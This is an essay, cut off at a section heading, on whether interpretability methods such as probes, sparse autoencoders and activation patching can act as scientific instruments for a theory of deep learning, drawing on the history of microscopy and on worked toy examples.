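# Interpretability methods as scientific instruments for a theory of deep learning

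## What a neural network exposes and what the methods compute

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure called training gradually changes the weights until the program does well on a set of examples. Deep learning is the training of networks with many successive stages of computation, called layers. Chatbots, image generators and machine translation run on such networks. Developers choose the training procedure but not the mechanisms it produces, and in almost all cases they do not understand those mechanisms, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

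Interpretability research tries to work out what those mechanisms are. Its practitioners often compare their methods to microscopes, which sets a high standard. Biologists used microscopes to see cells, and chemists used X-ray diffraction to find regular patterns in crystals. In both sciences, a theory then explained what the instrument had revealed. Whether interpretability methods have done as much for a theory of deep learning is an open question, and answering it requires some knowledge of what a network contains.

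### One prediction, step by step

Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the most common kind is trained only to predict the next token in a sequence. Our example is a transformer far smaller than any in use, with one layer, one attention head, one neuron and invented numbers, which receives the two tokens "President Barack".

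The network first looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. Suppose the vector for "Barack" is (2, 0, 1). This vector is the starting value of a running sum that every later part of the network takes as input and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, which contains three numbers in this example and hundreds to tens of thousands in real models.

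The attention head then moves information from one token's stream to another's. One set of its weights determines how much each position up to the current one counts, say 0.75 for "President" and 0.25 for "Barack". Another set determines what the head carries over from each position, say (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The weighted sum is (0, 3, 0), and adding it to the stream at "Barack" gives (2, 3, 1).

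The neuron next multiplies each number in the stream by the corresponding input weight (1, 1, −1) and adds the results: 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. This operation, called a dot product, recurs throughout the subject. A simple nonlinear function then turns negative values into zero and leaves the 4 unchanged. The neuron multiplies its output weights (0.5, 0, −0.25) by 4 and adds the result, (2, 0, −1), to the stream, which becomes (4, 3, 0).

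To make a prediction, the network takes the dot product of this final vector with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. If the token vectors are (1, 1, 0) for "Obama", (0, 1, 1) for "Lincoln" and (0, 0, 1) for "the", the logits are 7, 3 and 0. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, here about 98%, 2% and 0.1%.

Since every part only adds to the stream, the winning logit splits cleanly by origin. The looked-up vector contributes 2 of the 7, the head 3 and the neuron 2. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the same sum for a transformer of any size, and it lets researchers measure how much each component contributes directly to a prediction. (Real transformers also rescale the stream before each block, which complicates the sum a little.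 They are also much deeper: GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.)

If the next token in the training text is "Obama", the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it, about 0.02. If the next token were "Lincoln" instead, the loss would be about 4. The training loss is the average of these losses over the training text. For every weight, a computer can calculate how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These quantities are the gradients, and training repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

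The weights are the numbers in the lookup table, the head, the neuron and the output vectors, and they don't change after training ends. The 0.75, the 4 and the successive states of the stream are activations, which the network computes again for each input.

### A feature as a direction

Interpretability researchers mostly look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives the usual formal definition of a feature as a direction in the space of activations. Suppose the toy network represents "this text concerns an American president" by the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). To read the feature, we take the dot product of the stream with this direction. Before the head has acted, the stream at "Barack" is (2, 0, 1) and the reading is 1.2. Afterwards the stream is (2, 3, 1) and the reading is 3.6, so the head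 has strengthened the feature by 2.4. The third number in the stream doesn't affect the reading, because the direction's third number is 0, so the network could use it for something else.

No single number in the residual stream is the feature, and there is generally no reason to expect one to be. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream and adjusting all the matrices that interact with it would change the numbers but leave the network's behavior identical. Ferrando and colleagues argue that a single neuron is more likely to mean something by itself, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Even so, researchers keep finding single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A complete record of the activations therefore doesn't show which directions to read.

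### What the methods compute

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it. The two kinds support different conclusions. Observation can show that a property is readable from the activations, but the network may not use that property. Sharkey and colleagues criticize probes on these grounds, because probes detect correlations rather than causes. In an intervention, researchers change something inside the network and check how the output changes. Some methods don't fit neatly into either group.

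| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | Observes or intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from one place in the network, for many inputs that carry labels for a chosen property | A small model that predicts the property from the activations, and its accuracy | Observes |
| Logit lens | The residual stream at an intermediate layer | The logits that the network's final output step gives for that layer | Observes |
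| Activation patching | Two runs of the network and a chosen activation | The change in output when the value from one run replaces the value in the other | Intervenes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations for a very large number of inputs, without labels | A dictionary of directions, and for each input the few that are active | Observes; researchers often intervene along the directions afterwards |
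| Attribution graph | One prompt, and a more readable substitute model that imitates the network | A diagram of how features influence one another and the output | Observes the substitute; researchers test the diagram by intervening in the original |
| Local learning coefficient | A trained set of weights and the training data | One number for how degenerate the loss is around those weights, roughly how much freedom they have to change without raising it | Tries out many nearby weights, but does not test what any one component does |

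Several of these methods are used to find circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Unlike the other methods, the local learning coefficient describes the weights as a whole and provides no information about features.

### Complexity, not hidden parts

Everything in the table's second column is available to whoever holds the weights and the data. Someone who uses a commercial model through a website sees only text because the company chooses not to expose the rest. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) treats this access as a great cause for optimism and concludes that "the central challenge is not opacity, but complexity." A deep learning system has an architecture, a dataset, a task expressed as a loss to reduce, and a learning rule, and its makers have direct access to all four.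 They can also record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value during training.

Few sciences begin with as much access to what they study as deep learning does. Neuroscientists have nothing like it for the brain. Physicists had to infer laws of motion from observed trajectories, and they found the special cases first, since Newton's second law turned out to be a limiting case of relativity. According to the essay *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, the order is reversed in deep learning, because people already know the lowest-level law, which is the training rule.

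Neural networks are hard to understand because they are large and their parts are entangled. A modern system may have hundreds of billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens. How one weight changes at a given step depends on the others, and the course of training depends in subtle ways on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. The data may be the biggest obstacle, because nobody has a simple description of natural text or natural images as a whole, even though anyone with access can read any training example.

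This changes how interpretability methods can be compared to a microscope. A light microscope gives information that the naked eye could not get, whereas anything an interpretability method reports could already be computed from the weights and the data. Even activation patching, which produces runs that nobody had recorded before, only runs the same known program under altered conditions. A method contributes a choice of what to compute, and a poor choice may produce an artifact, a pattern that comes from the method or its settings and not from the network. Whether such a computation deserves to be called an instrument depends on how researchers guard against artifacts.

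### What a theory of deep learning would be

Simon and colleagues define a scientific theory of deep learning as one that describes what matters most about how a network trains, what it represents internally, which weights it ends up with and how well it performs. They want it to start from first principles, so that regularities in all four follow from the architecture, data and learning rule. Even a complete catalogue of what is inside one trained network would not be a theory in this sense.

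They call the theory they see emerging "learning mechanics", by analogy with physics. During training, the weights move through the space of possible weights somewhat as a body moves through ordinary space, and gradients act like the fields that transmit forces. Work in this style studies that motion, mostly describes aggregates rather than individual weights, and aims to make predictions about average behaviour that experiments could refute. Theorists may make assumptions about weights or performance, but should eventually derive those assumptions and say where the theory stops working. The programme's practical aims are to reduce trial and error in choosing training settings, guide dataset design, and give work on AI safety firmer foundations.

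Much of this is still only hoped for. For example, a language model's loss falls along a smooth power law as its size, data and computing budget grow, but no theory can reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. Another of the ten open problems in the paper is how to define a feature, including when features really are directions. For now, the dot-product picture above is a working assumption of interpretability research, not a result of the theory.

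A LessWrong post, *Quick paper review*, objects that even a successful learning mechanics would be less than the paper's title implies, because it is not meant to explain the algorithm that any particular network has learned. The post also complains that the field has mostly explained phenomena people already knew about, with little practical benefit beyond rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. The first objection is fair, and Simon and colleagues partly concede it when they write that the theory should not aim to describe everything. The theory could therefore succeed by its own standards and still leave unexplained much of what interpretability researchers report. The second objection is more serious for judging the theory, because explaining known measurements is weaker evidence than correctly predicting a new one.

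### A result the theory already has

According to the survey *Neural networks* (2023), a "gold standard" of understanding would be an exact solution for how learning unfolds over time in networks of any depth, on data of any structure. Nobody has such a solution, but *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how long a simplified network takes to learn each part of a task.

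Dropping the nonlinear functions simplifies the network. Its output is then the input multiplied by a series of weight matrices, which a single matrix could replace. Training is still complicated because the layers' weights are multiplied together. Saxe and colleagues use singular value decomposition to split the relation between inputs and correct outputs into independent modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs and has a strength *s*.

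For one mode, the network with a single hidden layer behaves like two weights in a row, *a* and *b*. Their product *u* = *ab* measures how much of the mode the network has learned, and training ends when *u* reaches *s*. Gradient descent changes *a* at a rate proportional to *b*(*s* − *ab*), and *b* at a rate proportional to *a*(*s* − *ab*). When both are tiny, each holds the other back, so learning starts slowly. If the two begin equal, the equations reduce to

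τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. The time to get from a starting value *u*₀ to a later value *u*₁ is then

*t* = (τ / 2*s*) · ln[ *u*₁(*s* − *u*₀) / *u*₀(*s* − *u*₁) ].

The main result is the *s* in the denominator, which makes the time a mode takes inversely proportional to its strength, apart from a weak logarithmic correction. If *u*₀ = 0.000001, a mode of strength 1 gets halfway after about 6.9τ, and a mode of strength 2 after about 3.6τ. The formula also gives the shape of the curve. The weaker mode takes about 5.8τ to reach a tenth of its final value and then only 2.2τ to go from a tenth to nine tenths, so the network would show a long plateau and then a rather sudden improvement.

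All of this can be calculated before training from the statistics of the data, the learning rate and the starting weights. The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs and specially aligned starting weights. To test how much these assumptions matter, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree, and then trained a nonlinear network on the same task. They found that the predicted curves were a reasonable approximation for both, but cautioned that the agreement in the nonlinear case probably depends on the problem. Other researchers have since found that a range of nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, which is the same general tendency.

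The nonlinear network's mode strengths could not be read directly from its weights. Saxe and colleagues instead computed the correlation between the inputs and the network's outputs at successive points in training, and measured how much of each mode that correlation contained. This calculation requires only a recording of the training run, but they had a reason to do it because of the theory.

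## What makes a method an instrument and an observation a trigger for theory

Several sciences changed when researchers could see their subject in finer detail. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) cite the microscope and X-ray crystallography, which helped researchers see DNA, as examples. They ask whether deep learning has reached a similar, if more modest, turning point. They had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, many in the image classifier InceptionV1, and found most neurons easier to understand than expected.

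Olah and colleagues only raise the possibility, and it is easier to test when stated as an argument:

1. New instruments have revealed phenomena that a theory then explained.
2. Interpretability methods reveal stable phenomena in neural networks.
3. So we can expect interpretability methods to prompt a theory of deep learning.

### How long the microscope took

In a 1665 book, Robert Hooke drew the little boxes in a slice of cork and named them cells, according to Science News' *Microscopes have come a long way since 1665*. Theodor Schwann proposed something close to modern cell theory 174 years later, in 1839, though one of his three claims, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues discuss Schwann's error and add that microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Hooke's book. They find this encouraging because some people also dismiss interpretability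 as too qualitative to be science.

In *Microscopes*, the philosopher Hacking gives a bleaker history of the period after Hooke, when the microscope hardly improved and became a toy that wealthy people bought with a box of ready-made slides. Its lenses smeared every point and focused red and blue light in different places. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. Hacking considers this sensible, since microscopes then showed mostly artifacts. Into the 1860s, scientists were still debating whether the globules they saw in living material were real, which they were not. Hacking thinks microscopes produced few memorable facts before 1860. Better optics helped after that, but the most immediate cause of progress was a set of new dyes that made transparent tissue visible.

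The first premise is therefore true of some instruments, but only after a long wait. It also rests on a list of successes that leaves out failures such as N-rays, a form of radiation that French physicists believed they had detected in the early twentieth century but that does not exist (Bogen and Woodward, 1988, *Saving the Phenomena*). Even a genuine picture may arrive before anyone can use it. In 1947 the cover of *Life* magazine showed an electron micrograph labelled as the first photograph of the gene. According to Hacking, the molecular biologist G. S. Stent later remarked that the label made no sense, given how little theory of the gene existed at the time.

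### Data, phenomena and artifacts

The second premise depends on what counts as a phenomenon. Bogen and Woodward distinguish phenomena, which theories explain, from data, which are evidence for phenomena. A chemist who measures the melting point of lead several times will get slightly different readings, even with a good thermometer, because each reading also depends on the purity of the sample, the thermometer and when the chemist notices the melting. The readings are the data, and the melting point is the phenomenon. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the average reading is a good estimate of the melting point, such as 327.5 ± 0.1 °C. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 °C, but not why the fourth reading was 327.8 °C.

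A phenomenon should be detectable with several kinds of apparatus, even though each produces its own data. In 1973 physicists at the European laboratory CERN found evidence of weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction between particles, in roughly 100 of about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks. Physicists at the American laboratory NAL found evidence of the same currents in 8 of about 330 records from electronic detectors. Bogen and Woodward would suspect an artifact if a supposed phenomenon appeared in only one very specialised body of data, or if its characteristics changed greatly with the detection procedure. *Data and phenomena* (Woodward, 2011) restates the distinction between the two and defends it against critics.

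This test works differently for neural networks. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) emphasise in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observations of a network are perfectly precise and experiments on it are perfectly reproducible. Running the same input through the same weights fifty times gives fifty identical readings. Unlike the chemist's scattered readings, these give no idea of how far to trust any one of them, so the researcher has to create scatter by changing things that ought not to matter.

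If a pattern disappears when the researcher adjusts a setting of the method, it is probably an artifact. If it survives that but disappears when someone retrains the network from different random weights, it may be a real fact about one network. A theory of deep learning could reasonably leave out such a fact, just as a theory of lead leaves out the impurities in one sample.

### Why anyone believes a microscope

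Hacking argues that microscopists can tell real structures from artifacts by comparing images from different kinds of microscope, which takes little theory of light. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer expected to prove that the microscope was creating them. He fixed slices of platelets to a metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with an electron microscope. He then stained the slices, photographed them with a fluorescence microscope, and compared the same squares. The dots were in the same places, so Skaer knew he was wrong. The two microscopes rely on almost unrelated physics, so it would be an absurd coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

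Skaer could reach this conclusion without knowing what dense bodies were. The agreement established that something was there, but biochemists would have to determine what it was and what it did.

Microscopists also interfere with what they see. If they push a glass needle through a cell wall and see fluid ooze from the tip into the chosen part of the cell, they have good reason to believe that part is there. The metal grid provides another check. Its makers draw the squares and letters in ink at a large size, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. Since they know what they drew, they can tell whether a microscope shows it correctly.

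Confidence of this kind can outlast the theory of the instrument. Physicists once thought that pictures from the field emission microscope showed the shadows of molecules, and later learned that they came from diffraction. They went on trusting the pictures. (Scientists had taken the pictures to confirm that benzene molecules are rings of six carbon atoms, which August Kekulé had proposed in 1865. In that case the theory was waiting for the observation.)

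Olah and colleagues come close to Hacking's standard with one kind of neuron. Certain neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. When the researchers optimised an image to activate one of them, the image filled with curves. The photographs and artificial images that strongly activated it also contained curves. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They could read a curve-detecting procedure from the incoming weights, and later neurons used the result to detect circles and spirals. They also set weights by hand to follow the same procedure, and the copy behaved much like the original.

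The last test resembles the metal grid in that the researchers knew exactly what they had built. To complete the parallel, they would need to run an interpretability method on a hand-built network and check whether the method recovered the known procedure.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many smaller weights had no known role and that the neurons may occasionally respond to something other than curves. They found curve detectors in several other image networks, but they say they have only anecdotal evidence that the same features form across models. Even so, the second premise looks true of curve detectors, although none of the seven tests explains why training produces them.

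Researchers have checked few patterns this thoroughly. Interpretability methods are also usually less independent than an electron beam and a fluorescent dye. A probe and a sparse autoencoder read the same activations, and both usually rely on the assumption that features are directions. If that assumption is wrong, their results can agree and still be misleading.

### Measuring before there is a theory

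The metal grid works as a check because someone already knows what is on it. Many quantities had no such standard when people first tried to measure them. Temperature was one, as the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check this, a physicist would have to compare the mercury's volume with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate.

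In the nineteenth century, Henri Victor Regnault made progress by setting a modest requirement that different thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely.

Researchers who look for features are in a similar position, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a method against. They can still apply Regnault's test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that independently trained sparse autoencoders may find different individual features while the subspaces those features occupy stay reproducible. On this evidence, only the subspaces pass the test. Passing is a minimum requirement, since thermometers of one type could all be wrong in the same way.

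### Images and diffraction patterns

Each point in a microscope image corresponds to a place in the specimen, whereas each spot in an X-ray diffraction pattern depends on the whole crystal. Researchers have to infer the arrangement of atoms from the diffraction pattern.

A light microscope and an X-ray diffraction experiment differ less in their physics than in their results. As Hacking explains, Ernst Abbe showed in 1873 that a light microscope also works by diffraction. Its lens collects the diffracted rays and recombines them into an image. An X-ray detector records the strength of each diffracted ray but not its phase, which is how far the ray's wave is shifted relative to the others. Without the phases, different structures can produce the same pattern.

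A small calculation shows how. Take an idealised one-dimensional crystal that repeats every 8 units, with four identical atoms in each repeat. The brightness of spot number *k* depends only on the distances *d* between the six pairs of atoms:

*I*(*k*) = 4 + 2 · Σ cos(2π*kd* / 8).

Atoms at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4 have the same pairwise distances as atoms at 0, 1, 2 and 5, namely 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4 units, measured the shorter way around the repeat. The arrangements differ, because only the first has an empty stretch of four units. Yet both give spots with brightness 2, 4, 2 and 0 for *k* = 1 to 4, so measuring brightness more precisely would not help a crystallographer choose between them. Other knowledge, such as how close these atoms can come to each other, might help.

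Sparse autoencoders resemble diffraction in this respect. Suppose a researcher records the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A dictionary with the two directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduces all three exactly, but it needs both directions for the last one. If the researcher adds (1, 1) as a third direction, each activation needs only one. Both dictionaries fit the activations, so the choice between them depends on whether the researcher prefers fewer active directions or a smaller dictionary. Hu and colleagues point out that, in general, the features a sparse autoencoder finds are not a unique decomposition of the network's activity.

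Other methods resemble other laboratory tools. Activation patching is like using a needle under a microscope, since the researcher changes something at a known place and observes the effect. The logit lens gives something closer to an image, with a separate reading for each layer, although it applies to every layer an output step that the network learned only for the final one. A probe is more like a stain, which reveals only the property the researcher has chosen. The local learning coefficient is like a thermometer in that it gives a single number for the whole network.

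Attribution graphs are harder to classify. Hacking contrasts an image of a cell, which the cell helps produce, with an accurate drawing, which someone makes from what they have already learned. An attribution graph is partly like a drawing, because it traces influences through a replacement model already trained to imitate the real network.

### Objections to calling these methods instruments

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that even if anyone with the weights can record everything in a network, researchers still have to posit and discover the variables that matter in the computation, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. Computation that helps them do this can therefore count as an instrument. The lead example supports this view, because a chemist can have every thermometer reading and still not know the melting point until someone analyses the readings. The comparison with particles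 also raises a doubt, because a posited feature may turn out not to exist.

A more serious worry is that the methods build in assumptions about what researchers will find. Microscopes also rely on theory, but Hacking notes that it is theory about light, independent of the cells under the lens. The theory behind a sparse autoencoder is about the network itself, because the design assumes that activations are sums of a few directions. It will return a dictionary of such directions whether or not the network works that way. Its defenders can reply that the assumption doesn't determine which directions appear, and that it can fail visibly, for example if the dictionary reproduces the activations badly or if changing a feature has no effect on the output. This is a good defence of particular features that pass such tests, but it gives much weaker support to the general assumption.

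Hu and colleagues start from the same worry. Their Principle 0 is that every inference about a mechanism depends on the measurement, so the choice of measurement is part of the evidence. The results of activation patching, for example, can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and which metric they use. Five further principles separate conclusions that are easy to run together:

- The unit of explanation, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, is itself a hypothesis. In the brain's prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode details of a task after excluding the neurons that individually respond to them.
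- As with probes, information that researchers can decode may go unused. Many parts of the human visual system carry information about an object's category, but only some of it predicts how people categorise the object.
- An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, yet birds with permanent damage there recover, because the brief silencing also disturbs other circuits. Language models can likewise compensate in part when researchers remove an attention head.
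- Knowing what each part does leaves open how the parts depend on one another. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the delay in the task ended, which suggests that each side can restore the other.
- Researchers should look for what stays the same across networks and conditions, and then reconsider whether they chose the right unit.

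Well-chosen examples, many from neuroscience, support these principles, but they don't test whether researchers who follow the principles make fewer mistakes. The principles also concern only the mechanisms in trained networks, not why training produces them.

Neural networks are human products, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that they still contain natural phenomena to discover, because nobody designs the solutions that training finds. They call interpretability "The Strange Science" because it uses the methods of natural science on objects that are both artificial and formal. Physicists also study things they have made. Hacking holds that most phenomena in physics are products of the laboratory, though Bogen and Woodward think this is true of only some.

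The objection does show that features found in one network may not appear in others. Olah and colleagues ask whether anyone would study cells in general if every species had completely different organelles. Similarly, if each network had its own unrelated features, researchers could describe networks one at a time, but a general theory would have little to explain.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether even a single network has one correct decomposition. The number and granularity of the features that sparse autoencoders find depend on the experimenter's choices. Many researchers treat this as a defect, but biologists study organs, cells and molecules without insisting that only one of them is real. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention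 for a given purpose. On this view, a decomposition can still be an artifact, as the microscopists' globules were. The view also means that a theorist has to specify the level of description at which a theory applies.

### Four questions and an invented example

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Dense bodies are a real phenomenon that an instrument revealed, and biologists could establish that much without any theory of them. A particular case supports the argument from the microscope only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

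1. Is the pattern in the network?
2. Was the method necessary to see it?
3. Did theorists set out to explain it?
4. Does the theory derive it, and predict something new that researchers then measured?

Suppose a small network learns to answer questions about birds from written descriptions. Every thousand training steps, researchers fit a probe to predict from the network's activations whether a bird is nocturnal. The probe's accuracy stays near chance (50%) until step 8,000, then reaches 95% by step 9,000.

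To find out whether this pattern is in the network, the researchers train ten more networks from different random weights, and the jump comes at about the same step in all of them. A sparse autoencoder, which receives no labels, also finds a direction that is active for owls and nightjars. When the researchers reverse this direction in a fully trained network, the network answers that owls hunt by day. If changing the probe's settings had moved the jump to step 3,000, the researchers would have had reason to suspect an artifact.

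They needed the probe only if they couldn't have learned the same thing without it. Williams and colleagues stress that a model's behaviour can itself reveal phenomena that need explaining. If the network's answers about hunting times also improved suddenly at step 8,000, anyone who tested it regularly could have noticed. But if the answers improved only at step 12,000, the network would have represented the distinction for 4,000 steps without using it in its answers, and testing those answers would not have shown this.

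The third question is historical, and dates and citations can help answer it. If a theorist reads about the jump and tries to work out why it comes so late, the observation has prompted a theory. If the theorist had already derived such delays from the training rule, the probe tested an existing prediction, as the field emission microscope did for Kekulé's benzene ring. The result would then be useful evidence for the theory, but the probe would not have prompted the theory.

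Finally, suppose the theorist derives that the delay is inversely proportional to the share of nocturnal birds in the training data, which was 10%. The original observation can't test this, because the theorist can choose a constant of 800 steps to make the formula fit (800 / 0.10 = 8,000). But once the constant is fixed, the formula predicts a delay of 4,000 steps for a share of 20% and 16,000 steps for a share of 5%. The researchers can test these predictions by training new networks on both mixtures. If the jump comes at step 10,000 when the share is 5%, the formula is wrong.

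## Linear probes and theories of how concepts are encoded

The probe in the bird example could have been a linear one, which makes its predictions with the formula

softmax(*Ah* + *b*),

where *h* is the vector of activations, *A* has one row of weights for each possible answer, and *b* adds a constant to each answer's score. For a yes-or-no property a single direction *w* is enough, and the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)). The toy network in the first section had the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) for texts about American presidents. With a constant of −2.4, a probe along that direction would give 23% before the attention head acts and 77% afterwards.

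To train a probe, researchers run the network on labelled inputs, save the activations, and adjust *A* and *b* until the probe's predictions match the labels as well as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on inputs that were not used to train it.

The direction a probe finds depends heavily on the examples used to train it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) discuss a probe for politicians in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. If all the examples are people's names, the probe may find a direction for anything political. If the examples are politicians' names and random tokens, it may find a direction for people in general.

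When a probe scores well, a researcher may want to claim that the activations contain the information, that they hold it in a simple form, or that the network uses it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

### Controls for probes

The first claim is often nearly trivial. Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. A probe that tags nouns and verbs correctly may have learned the tagging itself, using the activations for little more than the identity of the words.

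To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and trained probes to predict it. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe was much better at memorising tags but barely better at predicting parts of speech. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its random-tag score to 80.6% and its part-of-speech score by only 0.1 points.

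*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a high score on random tags may not come from what the probe itself learned. Its probing method scored 74.48% on such tags, although other tests in the paper had suggested that the method learned little by itself. Activations usually identify the current word, so they already contain most of the information the random task requires.

Researchers have since adapted the control to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by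 an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

None of this shows that a network uses what a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. A probe nevertheless recovered tense from one network's activations with 82.79% accuracy, against 82.93% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from word vectors that other researchers had trained beforehand. With random starting vectors the scores fell to about 63%, still above the 50% of guessing and still nearly equal. (These probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the result concerns decodability in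 general and not linear form.)

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses the information that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words.

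| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.50% | 94.12% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Grammatical relation between words | 738 | 76.00% | 94.12% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |

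The part-of-speech result is good evidence that BERT uses this information, because deleting it did far more damage than random deletion. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but BERT predicted words slightly better without them. The layers before the deletion may already have used them. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT also uses grammatical relations, but this is less convincing, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and random deletion did nearly as much harm. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of deletion.

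### The Othello board

The difference between containing information and holding it in a simple form became important in work on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million legal but otherwise random games. The network received only lists of moves, never a board, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. This rose to just 0.02% when the training data excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the network had not just memorised games.

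An obvious explanation is that the network keeps track of the board, but this can't be established from its moves alone. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but on the untrained network they did little better than linear ones. The researchers also adjusted the activations until a nonlinear probe classified the disc on one square differently, and the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. They concluded that the network represented the board, though not in a simple linear form.

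*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained network and changed only the labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent rather than as black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, against about 75% with the old ones. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A direction that picks out black discs on odd turns therefore picks out white discs on even turns, so no single direction picks out black discs on every turn.

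Nanda and colleagues then added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a chosen square to the residual stream and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. When they flipped a disc this way, the network made an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 with the earlier, more complicated method. The network therefore uses these directions to predict moves. This work reused one set of weights, so it does not show whether a network retrained from different random weights would encode the board the same way. The encoded board also does not fully explain the network's predictions, because late in the game the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable.

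The second study is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. Nanda and colleagues present their result as a sign that the hypothesis has predictive power, and the hypothesis did give them a reason to keep looking after linear probes had failed. But their experience also shows that the hypothesis is hard to refute, because anyone whose linear probe fails can propose different labels. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this problem themselves. If a network that computes gravity has a neuron equal to the square of a distance, one could say that the neuron represents distance nonlinearly or that it represents squared distance linearly.

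They left open why training should produce linear representations. They suggested only that matrix multiplication makes it easy for each neuron to pick out the linear features it uses.

### Why a concept might become a direction

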